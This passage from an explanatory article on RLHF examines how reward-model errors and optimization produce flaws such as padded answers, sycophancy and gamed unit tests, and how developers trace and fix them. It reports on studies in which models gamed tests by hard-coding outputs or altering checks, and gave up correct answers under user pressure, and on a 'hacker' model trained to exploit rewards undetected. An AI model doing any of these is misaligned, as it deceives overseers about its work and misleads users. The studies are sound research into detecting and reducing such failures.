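A developer can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Its final layer computes the score as $r = w^\top h$, where $h$ is a list of numbers that represents the response inside the model and $w$ is a list of weights. Fein and colleagues took the average difference in $h$ between padded and concise answers, scaled it to length one and called the result $p$. They then removed the part of $h$ that points along $p$, which changes the score to

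$$r' = w^\top h - (p^\top h)(w^\top p).$$

The second term is the part of the reward given for looking long. The method reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 in the older reward model, and also reduced the penalty for admitting uncertainty. It failed for agreement with the user, because removing that direction made the reward models less likely to agree with users, whether right or wrong. Such a correction can work only if the model represents the flaw separately from the quality that goes with it.

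Remedies that target a single bias can also shift the problem to another feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that they redirect optimization pressure instead of removing it. If complete answers tend to be both long and well formatted, a reward model that can no longer use length may still rely on formatting.

Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, are a common remedy. Averaging cancels errors that differ between the models. But if all of them learned from the same 100 comparisons that longer answers usually win, the average will reward length too. Fein and colleagues also point out that ensembles can't target one unwanted feature and remove it. Using reward models built on different pretrained models might cancel some inherited leanings, such as those toward love or freedom, but not a shortcut that all of them learned from the labels.

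## What does optimization do with the reward model's verdicts?

The reward model's scoring errors reach users only through optimization, which uses the scores to adjust the probabilities of the policy's outputs. Optimization can leave a flaw in place even though the reward model scores it lower, and it can make a rare flaw common if the reward model overrates it.

### From scores to probabilities

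The exact solution given in the first section multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$. For two responses to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels, and the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{\beta\,(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}.$$

Now suppose a flaw occurs in a share $p$ of the reference model's responses, and a share $q$ of the raters' labels favors the flawed version. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the flawed version a lead of $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is negative if most raters reject it. The flaw's share $s$ after optimization then satisfies

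$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, the new odds are the reference model's odds times the raters' odds. With $\beta=2$, the raters' odds count twice.

InstructGPT's penalty weight of 0.02 corresponds to $\beta=50$. At that strength, the exact solution would almost eliminate a flaw that the reward model clearly penalizes, and would put a flaw that it overrates in nearly every response. But a real run ends after a limited number of steps, so the policy may stop far from that solution and behave as if $\beta$ were much smaller.

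The formula also leaves out how training searches for good responses. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of reward hacking that when a valid proof and a fabricated argument earn the same score, strong optimization pushes the policy toward whichever is easier to produce. The exact solution keeps the two in the same ratio as before training, so if the effect is real, it must come from the order in which training finds and learns responses.

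### Flaws that the reward model scores correctly

Suppose 20% of the reference model's responses have a flaw, so the odds are 1 to 4. If raters erred 5% of the time, optimization at $\beta=1$ divides the odds by 19, leaving the flaw in 1.3% of responses. If raters erred 25% of the time, it divides the odds by only 3, leaving the flaw in 7.7%. The reward model ranks the sound response above the flawed one in both cases, so checking its rankings against careful judgments would reveal no errors.

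Stronger optimization makes the remaining flawed responses rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Reducing them to one response in 10,000 requires $\beta=2.7$ with the more careful raters and $\beta=7.1$ with the others.

The result also depends on how the flaw is distributed across prompts. In this example, it occurs in 20% of the responses to every prompt. If it instead occurred in 99% of the responses to a fifth of the prompts and never in the rest, the overall rate would be almost the same, at 19.8%. But at $\beta=1$, with raters who err 5% of the time, optimization would reduce it only to 16.8%, because on the affected prompts there are few responses without the flaw to favor. A habit like accepting false premises may well be concentrated in this way.

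In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured a flaw that persisted even though the reward was mostly correct. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming tasks with visible unit tests, the automatic checks that code must pass. The model could solve a task properly or game the tests by writing the expected outputs into the code or altering the tests. Many laypeople would miss such cheating, but a programmer who read the code would usually notice it.

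Before reinforcement learning, the model gamed 3.8% of tasks, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share to 56.9%. The researchers then added a classifier that lowered the reward of responses it flagged as exploiting the reward model. Among high-scoring responses, exploits kept about 7% of their reward and genuine responses kept about 80%. After training with this reward, the model still gamed 18.4% of tasks.

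That is a third of the earlier rate but nearly five times the rate before training. If the corrected reward had scored every gamed response below a sound one, the exact solution would have reduced the share of gamed responses to below 3.8%. Most likely, the classifier misjudged about 5% of responses, and optimization favored the exploits it missed. The case is therefore mixed, because the corrected reward scored most of the gamed responses correctly but overrated a small share of them.

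### Flaws that the reward model overrates

If 75% of raters prefer the flawed version, each unit increase in $\beta$ triples the odds of the flaw. A flaw that appears in 2% of the reference model's responses would appear in 5.8% at $\beta=1$, 36% at $\beta=3$ and 83% at $\beta=5$.

Real flaws vary in how they score, so a single lead is a simplification. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. Let $g(x,y)$ be any feature of a response, for example 1 if it endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Then

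$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

Under the exact solution, the average of $g$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, subtracting the average of $g$ under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ leaves the covariance of $g$ and $e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z(x)$. This covariance is positive if responses with the feature tend to have larger weights $e^{\beta r}$.

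For a flaw that is either present or absent, the change in its share becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of flawed and sound responses. In the example with $\beta=1$, these are 3 and 1, and $Z=1.04$. The change is $0.0196\times 2/1.04$, or 3.8 percentage points, which takes the share from 2% to 5.8%. The factor $p(1-p)$ is zero if the reference model always or never shows the flaw, so optimization can then do nothing in either direction.

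When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, so whether the flaw spreads depends only on whether flawed responses have a higher average reward than sound ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these averages the mean reward gap. It comes from raters' choices between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them.

With stronger optimization, the mean gap can mislead because a few responses with very high scores dominate the average weight. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction of the change reverses as $\beta$ grows. An invented variant of it is more worrying for visible flaws. Suppose every sound response scores 1 and flawed responses score 0, except that one flawed response in 100 scores 4 because the reward model badly overrates something in it. The mean gap is then strongly against the flaw. If the flaw starts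 at 20%, it falls to 12% at $\beta=1$, then rises to 51% at $\beta=2$ and 95% at $\beta=3$. A developer who saw only the result at $\beta=1$ might conclude that more optimization would remove the flaw.

Shapira and colleagues tested the mean-gap condition on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges an earlier answer. One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the responses written to support the user had the higher average score.

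They then used best-of-$N$ sampling, a simple form of optimization that draws $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest reward. As $N$ grew, sycophancy became more common on prompts with a positive gap and rarer on those with a negative gap. This is partly expected, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and to pick the responses. But they had measured the gap on responses from a different model, so it carries over from one set of responses to another. They collected no human judgments of these responses, so they could not tell whether the raters or the reward model caused the gap.

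A flaw can also spread when the reward model penalizes it on most prompts. Suppose the rate of agreement starts at 20% on every prompt, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than the alternative on 35% of prompts and one point lower on the other 65%. At $\beta=1$, the overall rate barely changes, to 19.6%. At $\beta=3$, it rises to 30%, because agreement reaches about 83% on the prompts where it scores higher and falls to about 1% on the rest. As $\beta$ grows further, the overall rate approaches 35%, the share of prompts on which the reward model favors agreement.

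As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. They prove that the smallest sufficient penalty is

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

whenever this is positive. Among all policies no more sycophantic than the reference model, the one that results is the closest to the ordinary RLHF solution. For the flaw that 75% of raters prefer, $\lambda$ is 1.10 points, which holds it at its original 2%. Doubling the penalty would push it below 0.1% at $\beta=3$. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs. Detectors make mistakes too, and a policy can learn to exploit them. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty themselves, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ sampling.

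### Overoptimization without rater error

Tracking a policy's quality during training requires many judgments at every step, which is expensive with human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the "gold" standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized policies against them while tracking the gold score. Because the labels contained no slips, disagreements or shifting moods, any loss of quality had to come from the later stages.

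The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller reward model's own score kept rising. This happened with best-of-$n$ sampling and with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score's gain with two formulas. Both use $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

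The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model's size and data. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The reinforcement learning curve also peaks, but it returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the result of a run with up to 60,000.

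One example from their experiments is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, the small reward model picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado full of sharp debris, which it scored at 0.90. The gold model scored the sponge at 0.48 and the tornado at −0.34. A rater needs no expertise to see that a tornado does not hold water. The example also shows a weakness of the method, because from 30,000 samples the small model picked a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge.

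Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. Suppose its score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold score then rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the observed score:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain is real. The real gain is smaller than the measured one, but it never turns into a loss. A decline requires errors that worsen as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, which is the drift that $C_{\text{pol}}$ measures. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

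Larger reward models and more data both reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. Of two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy did not exploit the reward model more, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

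The gold model stands in for the raters, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation. Their experiment does not test what happens when the labels themselves are wrong. An average gold score also does not show what kind of flaw lowered it, and an ordinary rater might miss some of these flaws.

### Changing the reward during training

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and added a version in which 25% of the labels were wrong. As the gold standard, they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. A policy optimized against a single reward model overoptimized whether the labels were clean or noisy.

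Their remedy was an ensemble of five reward models, trained on the same data from different random starting points. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. For example, if the models score one answer 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and another answer 1.2 each, the averages are 1.4 and 1.2. Averaging therefore favors the first answer, which a single model may have overrated. Taking the lowest score favors the second answer, 1.2 to 1. The disagreement penalty that worked best in the experiments also favors the second answer, because it lowers the first answer's score to 1.08 and leaves the second's at 1.2.

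With best-of-$n$ sampling, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimization up to 12,500 samples, with or without label noise. Averaging still overoptimized when labels were noisy. All three improved the final gold score, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to stop it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly lowered the final quality.

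These results look better than the last section's warning about shared errors would suggest because the gold model supplied the labels, so the labels had no shared preference for a flaw. The ensemble could remove errors that came from random starting points and random label noise. Beigi and colleagues tested an average of several reward models on known biases, which the models are likely to share, and it removed only part of the bias.

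Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address the drift directly. A reward model that is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly has to compromise. It settles on the compromise that works best for the reference model's responses, even with unlimited data. After optimization, the policy writes different responses, and another compromise would suit them better. The researchers therefore retrain the reward model on the old comparisons and give more weight to those the new policy would be likely to produce. For a comparison between a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the weight is

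$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Raters don't have to label anything new. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the final policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, as scored by a gold model, compared with 62.9% after ordinary training. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 79.8% and 64.9%. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about three percentage points.

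It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the reweighting. Extreme weights make training unstable, so the method raises them to the power 0.001. A comparison that the new policy would produce a million times as often then counts at most 1.4% more. The method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate test, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came without any correction of the reward model. The method also can't add comparisons that were never collected, so if no rater saw a padded answer, there is no comparison to give more weight to.

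The classifier that Beigi and colleagues used against code gaming is part of a more aggressive approach. They first train a copy of the language model as a "hacker", which tries to earn high scores from a fixed reward model without being caught. A second model, the "auditor", learns to tell the hacker's exploits from good responses by reading the reward model's internal activations. During normal training, the auditor reduces the reward of suspicious responses. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. An answer counts as sycophantic if the model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees.

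| Training | Sycophantic answers | Average length of a summary | Gamed programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 tokens | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 tokens | 56.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 tokens | 43.7% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 tokens | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 tokens | 32.3% |
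| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 tokens | 18.4% |

The auditor did best on all three flaws, with little loss of helpfulness. On the sycophancy task, the model scored 78.6 for helpfulness with the auditor, compared with 79.2 after ordinary training and 70.1 with the KL penalty. But none of the remedies brought any of the flaws below its rate before reinforcement learning. They limited the damage from optimization, whereas a reward that scored these flaws correctly would have reduced the flaws.

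The experiments also show that a high score can be weak evidence of a good response after heavy optimization. In one set of programming responses that the reward model scored above 0.85, the researchers counted 2 genuine solutions and 303 exploits. Exploits spread between tasks, too. A model trained only to game programming tests became more sycophantic, from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it was never rewarded for agreeing with users.

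The auditor needs access to the reward model's internals, and GPT-4, not people, decided which programs counted as gamed. Beigi and colleagues also note that failures caused by the preference data may need other remedies. The auditor learns what counts as good from the responses that raters preferred, so it would treat a flaw that raters like as a sign of real quality.

### Stopping early

Developers can stop training before quality collapses or use a larger KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues found that the two have much the same effect. In their experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty, though they caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

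Stopping early limits the spread of overrated flaws but also the removal of correctly scored ones. We can combine the two examples from the start of this section if we assume that the flaws occur independently and that their effects on the score add up. One flaw starts at 20%, and 75% of raters reject it. The other starts at 2%, and 75% of raters prefer it.

| Optimization strength $\beta$ | Flaw that raters reject | Flaw that raters prefer | Flaws per 100 responses |
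|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 2.0% | 22.0 |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 3.4% | 16.0 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 5.8% | 13.5 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 15.5% | 18.2 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |

Average quality peaks a little above $\beta=1$, where about 13 flaws per 100 responses remain. By then the policy is much better overall, but the second flaw has become about three times as common. A developer who stops there can therefore release a model with a visible flaw that optimization has made worse.

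The peak is hard to find because the reward model's score gives no sign of it. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the most recent large measurement, suggests how the safe amount of optimization depends on the data. The study used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of Gao and colleagues', and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons.

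Their theory treats optimization as picking the best of many responses whose qualities are random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two limits apply. A policy that may move by a KL divergence of $K$ can do about as well as picking the best of $e^K$ draws, and the best of $n$ draws exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. That gives a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second limit comes from the labels. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the policy has no information about the rest. If each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$, the gain is at most

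$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

So the useful amount of optimization grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence, which in best-of-$N$ sampling means roughly ten times as many candidates. If the peak gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 11%.

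The measurements fit this pattern well. A straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score with clean labels, and about 95% with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the clean ones. For the smallest reward model, though, a line in $\ln M$ fit almost as well. The good fit is somewhat surprising because the theory assumes that learning about one response reveals nothing about another, which is false for language models.

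The experiment is a weaker guide to practice than its size suggests. The researchers always used 300 comparisons per prompt and varied the total by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The results therefore partly reflect the benefit of covering more kinds of prompt. The researchers used the gold score to locate each peak, but a developer does not have that score. They selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and no people took part.

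### Collecting new labels

Developers can also have raters judge the new policy's responses, train a new reward model on them and continue from there. Gao and colleagues calculated what this could achieve. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds with a fresh reward model each time, their formula for reinforcement learning becomes

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k),$$

a gain of $b\,d\log k$ over a single round. They did not run the experiment. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good for the current policy as the first was for the original one. Under that assumption, the highest achievable gain is proportional to the number of rounds, which can't continue indefinitely, and the researchers expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

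The benefit of new labels for a given flaw depends on how raters judge it when they see it. Suppose the first reward model overrates a flaw that raters reject, and a round with $\beta=1$ raises it from 2% to 5.8% of responses. The flaw is now easier to catch, because 11% of random pairs set a flawed response against a sound one, up from 4%. If a new reward model is trained on these pairs and 75% of the labels reject the flaw, a second round brings it back to 2% and a third to 0.7%. New labels work well here because the raters' own judgment corrects the reward model's mistake.

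New labels don't correct a flaw that most raters prefer. If 75% of raters choose the flawed version every time, three rounds with $\beta=1$ raise the flaw's frequency from 2% to 5.8%, then to 15.5% and 35.5%. A single round with $\beta=3$ would give the same result, because each round reweights the result of the one before. New labels also don't correct a flaw that appears only on prompts the developer still doesn't collect.

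## How can a particular flaw be traced to its stage?

Before choosing how to fix a flaw in a finished model, a developer needs to know which stage of training introduced it. The developer can do the first checks without a new training run.

### Causes outside training

Some visible flaws don't come from training, because the output users see also depends on the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation) and on the software that serves the model.

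Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company traced a drop in quality to a line in its coding tool's system prompt. The line, added in April 2026, limited final answers to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Weeks of internal tests had found no harm. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the length limit had lowered the scores of two Claude models by 3%.

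The second example was a caching bug. Claude Code was supposed to discard a model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead it discarded the reasoning at every later turn, so the model lost track of why it had made its earlier choices and began to repeat itself. The bug got past code review and automated tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes an earlier episode in which three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. At first the complaints looked like normal variation.

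Information about the user can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) placed a matching user profile directly before the question in tests of 14 models. Inappropriate agreement with the user rose by 7 percentage points, although the models had not changed.

To check whether a flaw comes from text or software added to the model, developers can send the same prompts to the bare model and the full product, which takes a few thousand model calls. If the bare model also has the flaw, the cause is in its training. If only the product has it, the flaw depends on the added text or software, but training may still contribute, because a system prompt can bring out a habit that training instilled.

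### Raters, labels and scores

Once the bare model shows the flaw, the developer might take 200 prompts that drew a flawed answer, pair each answer with the same answer without the flaw, and ask people who did not label the training data which is better. With three people judging each pair at three minutes per judgment, this takes 30 hours of work. The developer can then estimate the share of pairs in which the majority rejects the flaw to within about 7 percentage points.

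If these raters prefer the flawed answers, the original raters probably did too, and the flaw entered at labeling. If some of them get the original instructions and others get only a plain question, a difference between the groups would suggest that the instructions contributed. Ouyang and colleagues could have used this test to check their suspicion that their instructions caused the hedging about the pumpkin.

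If fresh raters reject the flaw, the developer can search the rated data for similar prompts and read the labels. Reading by hand works for a few hundred pairs, and beyond that an AI grader can help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three public datasets and had a model grade how far each response agreed with the user. The more agreeable response was preferred more often than it was rejected, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws its raters from five countries. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in the Arena votes and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The developer therefore has to search the data that trained the model, since another dataset may lean the other way.

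Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that models do not generally learn flattery from human preference data, but optimization can amplify a weak preference. In Anthropic's data, annotators preferred the more agreeable response in 59% of the pairs that differed in agreeableness. If nothing else mattered, training on that preference at $\beta=3$ would nearly triple the odds of an agreeable answer.

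The developer can also score flawed and clean answers to the same prompt with the reward model, which takes little computation and no human labor. If fresh raters reject the flaw, the developer can use the labels and scores together to identify the stage where it entered training.

| Labels on similar prompts | Reward model's score for the flawed answer | Entry stage |
|---|---|---|
| None exist | Any | Sampling |
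| Favor the flaw, split evenly, or compare only flawed answers | Any | Labeling |
| Count against the flaw | Equal to the clean answer's or higher | Reward modeling |
| Count against the flaw | Lower than the clean answer's | Optimization |

The last row assumes that the developer trained on this reward alone. Many developers combine several rewards, and another may have outweighed this one.

### When the flaw appeared

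Plotting a flaw's frequency across saved checkpoints shows whether the model had it before preference training. A flat line suggests that the flaw doesn't affect the reward, and a rising line suggests that the flaw increases it. A line that falls without reaching zero suggests that optimization stopped too early.

The check requires saved checkpoints and many samples. Among 1,000 responses, a flaw with a true rate of 1% appears about ten times on average, but it could appear four or sixteen times by chance.

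In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on successive versions of three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. On average, the versions trained only on example answers were about as sycophantic as the versions after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four.

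Measuring intermediate checkpoints can change which stage appears responsible for a flaw. Learning from example answers more than doubled the rate at which SmolLM3 gave up correct answers under pressure, from 24.5% at an intermediate checkpoint to 53.4%. Comparing the 53.4% only with the pretrained model's 65.9% would make that training look like an improvement.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, got a different result for OLMo 3. Preference training raised the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 12% to 32%. In Yang and colleagues' most similar test, the share rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and short objections such as "Are you sure?", while Yang and colleagues used math and medical questions and increasingly forceful rebuttals.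 The stronger pressure may have made the model abandon so many correct answers before preference training that it hid a change that milder pressure revealed. A developer should therefore plot the flaw that users complained about, under conditions like theirs.

Preference training may be partly responsible for a flaw even if the flaw's rate stays flat throughout that stage. The flaw began earlier, but raters' judgments should have removed it, and some stage prevented that. Yang and colleagues also note that frontier models wrote a sizable share of the example answers. Those models had already been through preference training, so human preferences may have influenced the answers.

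### Created and inherited failures

A model's average failure rate does not show whether the same prompts fail before and after reinforcement learning. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared results before and after, prompt by prompt. They trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their crudest reward checked only the form of the answer and strongly favored refusal. After training on it, the smallest model exploited the reward in 42.6% of its answers, as judged by a larger AI model.

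To separate failures that reinforcement learning creates from those already present, Yao and colleagues define the *newly rewarded failure rate*. This is the share of exploits among the prompts on which the new answer earns a higher reward than the old one. In several settings this rate exceeded the overall share of exploits, and they conclude that reinforcement learning creates failures.

The measure supports a weaker conclusion, because it doesn't account for whether the old answer was sound. Suppose the judge flags 400 of 1,000 answers after training, and the reward rose on 500 prompts, including 250 with flagged answers. The newly rewarded failure rate is 50%, above the overall 40%. But the model may have failed on 150 of those 250 prompts before training. Counting the prompts that went from a sound answer to a flawed one would be more direct, using several samples per prompt because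 answers vary.

Comparing a model's answers from before and after training can help show whether training created a flaw. In one set of experiments, an AI judge scored both sets of answers on a ten-point scale. With a crude reward, even the largest model got worse on 54.9% of prompts. With a better reward that also checked for keywords from a reference answer, the smallest model's average score rose by 0.21, yet 40% of its answers got worse. A developer who looks only at the average could therefore miss a flaw that training created. These experiments used automated rewards and an AI judge, so they provide no evidence on how often rewards learned from people create failures.

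### Tracing behavior to particular comparisons

A developer can also try to find the training examples responsible for a flaw. One method uses *influence functions*, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a comparison $d$, the estimate is

$$\mathcal{I}(d) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d).$$

Here $\ell(d)$ is the reward model's training loss on that comparison, $L_{\text{val}}$ is its loss on a small set of trusted comparisons, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. A positive value means the comparison pushes the reward model away from the trusted judgments.

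In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Anthropic's public data on helpfulness. They chose trusted comparisons in which a concise answer had won, then looked for training labels that conflicted with them. Human reviewers found 47 mislabeled comparisons among the 100 most suspicious, compared with 13 among a random 100. Preparing 100,000 comparisons took 11 hours of computation, and the search took 92 seconds. However, *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports that such estimates take a lot of computation even at smaller scales.

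The method needs a set of trusted comparisons for the suspected flaw. In a separate test with deliberately reversed labels, Min and colleagues needed only about 50 trusted comparisons, but these had to come from similar data. When they came from another dataset, the method ranked a biased label above an unbiased one only 62% of the time, down from 80%.

Probes are a faster alternative. The developer records how preference training changed the model's internal activations on prompts that provoke the flaw, then looks for comparisons whose preferred and rejected responses produce activations that differ in the same direction. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that probe-based methods perform comparably to influence functions and run over ten times faster. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Aranguri and Xiao used a probe to study why OLMo 2, after preference training, began complying with harmful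 requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. According to Blank and colleagues, removing the 30,000 most suspicious comparisons reduced the behavior by 63%.

The same method failed on the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found in OLMo 3. Removing 60,000 comparisons did not reduce it. Reading the data did not help either. Only 11 examples included a user who corrected a fact, and the model did not wrongly give in in any of them. When exactly one of two responses accepted a false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

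The flaw came from how the developers had built the data. In about half of the pairs, a large model had written the preferred response and a small one the rejected response. The large model gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 only on these pairs, it gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they reversed the labels. Although each pair looked harmless, together they moved the policy toward the large model's behavior.

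According to the table above, this flaw entered at sampling, because no pair showed a model giving in. The rising frequency and the reversed labels show that the preference data still had an effect, which a developer who stopped at the empty search might miss.

Tracing a flaw to particular responses in reinforcement learning is less reliable still. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behavior with a known cause by rewarding a small model for answering one nonsense word with another. Ranking training steps by the size of their updates, without using any information about the behavior, found the responsible steps more than four times as often as chance. This matched or beat the best method targeted at the behavior in two of three training runs. One method seemed to identify the responsible individual responses in one run, but its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where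 0.5 is chance, when Nautiyal drew new samples from the same model.

Retraining without the suspected data gives a clearer answer. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the responsible responses lowered the planted behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing an equal number of random ones had no effect. But each suspected set of data requires a new training run.

### The goblins

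OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that used several of these checks. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in its metaphors asked colleagues to count them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger one.

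Users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for a playful mentor, received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt explained part of the quirk, but it could not be the whole cause, because GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

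OpenAI then compared the rewards given to outputs with and without a creature word for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favored outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI also plotted mentions over training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although this reward applied only with the prompt. Later training reinforced the habit because developers reused some of the model's outputs as example answers. A search of GPT-5.5's examples found many goblins and gremlins, and further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

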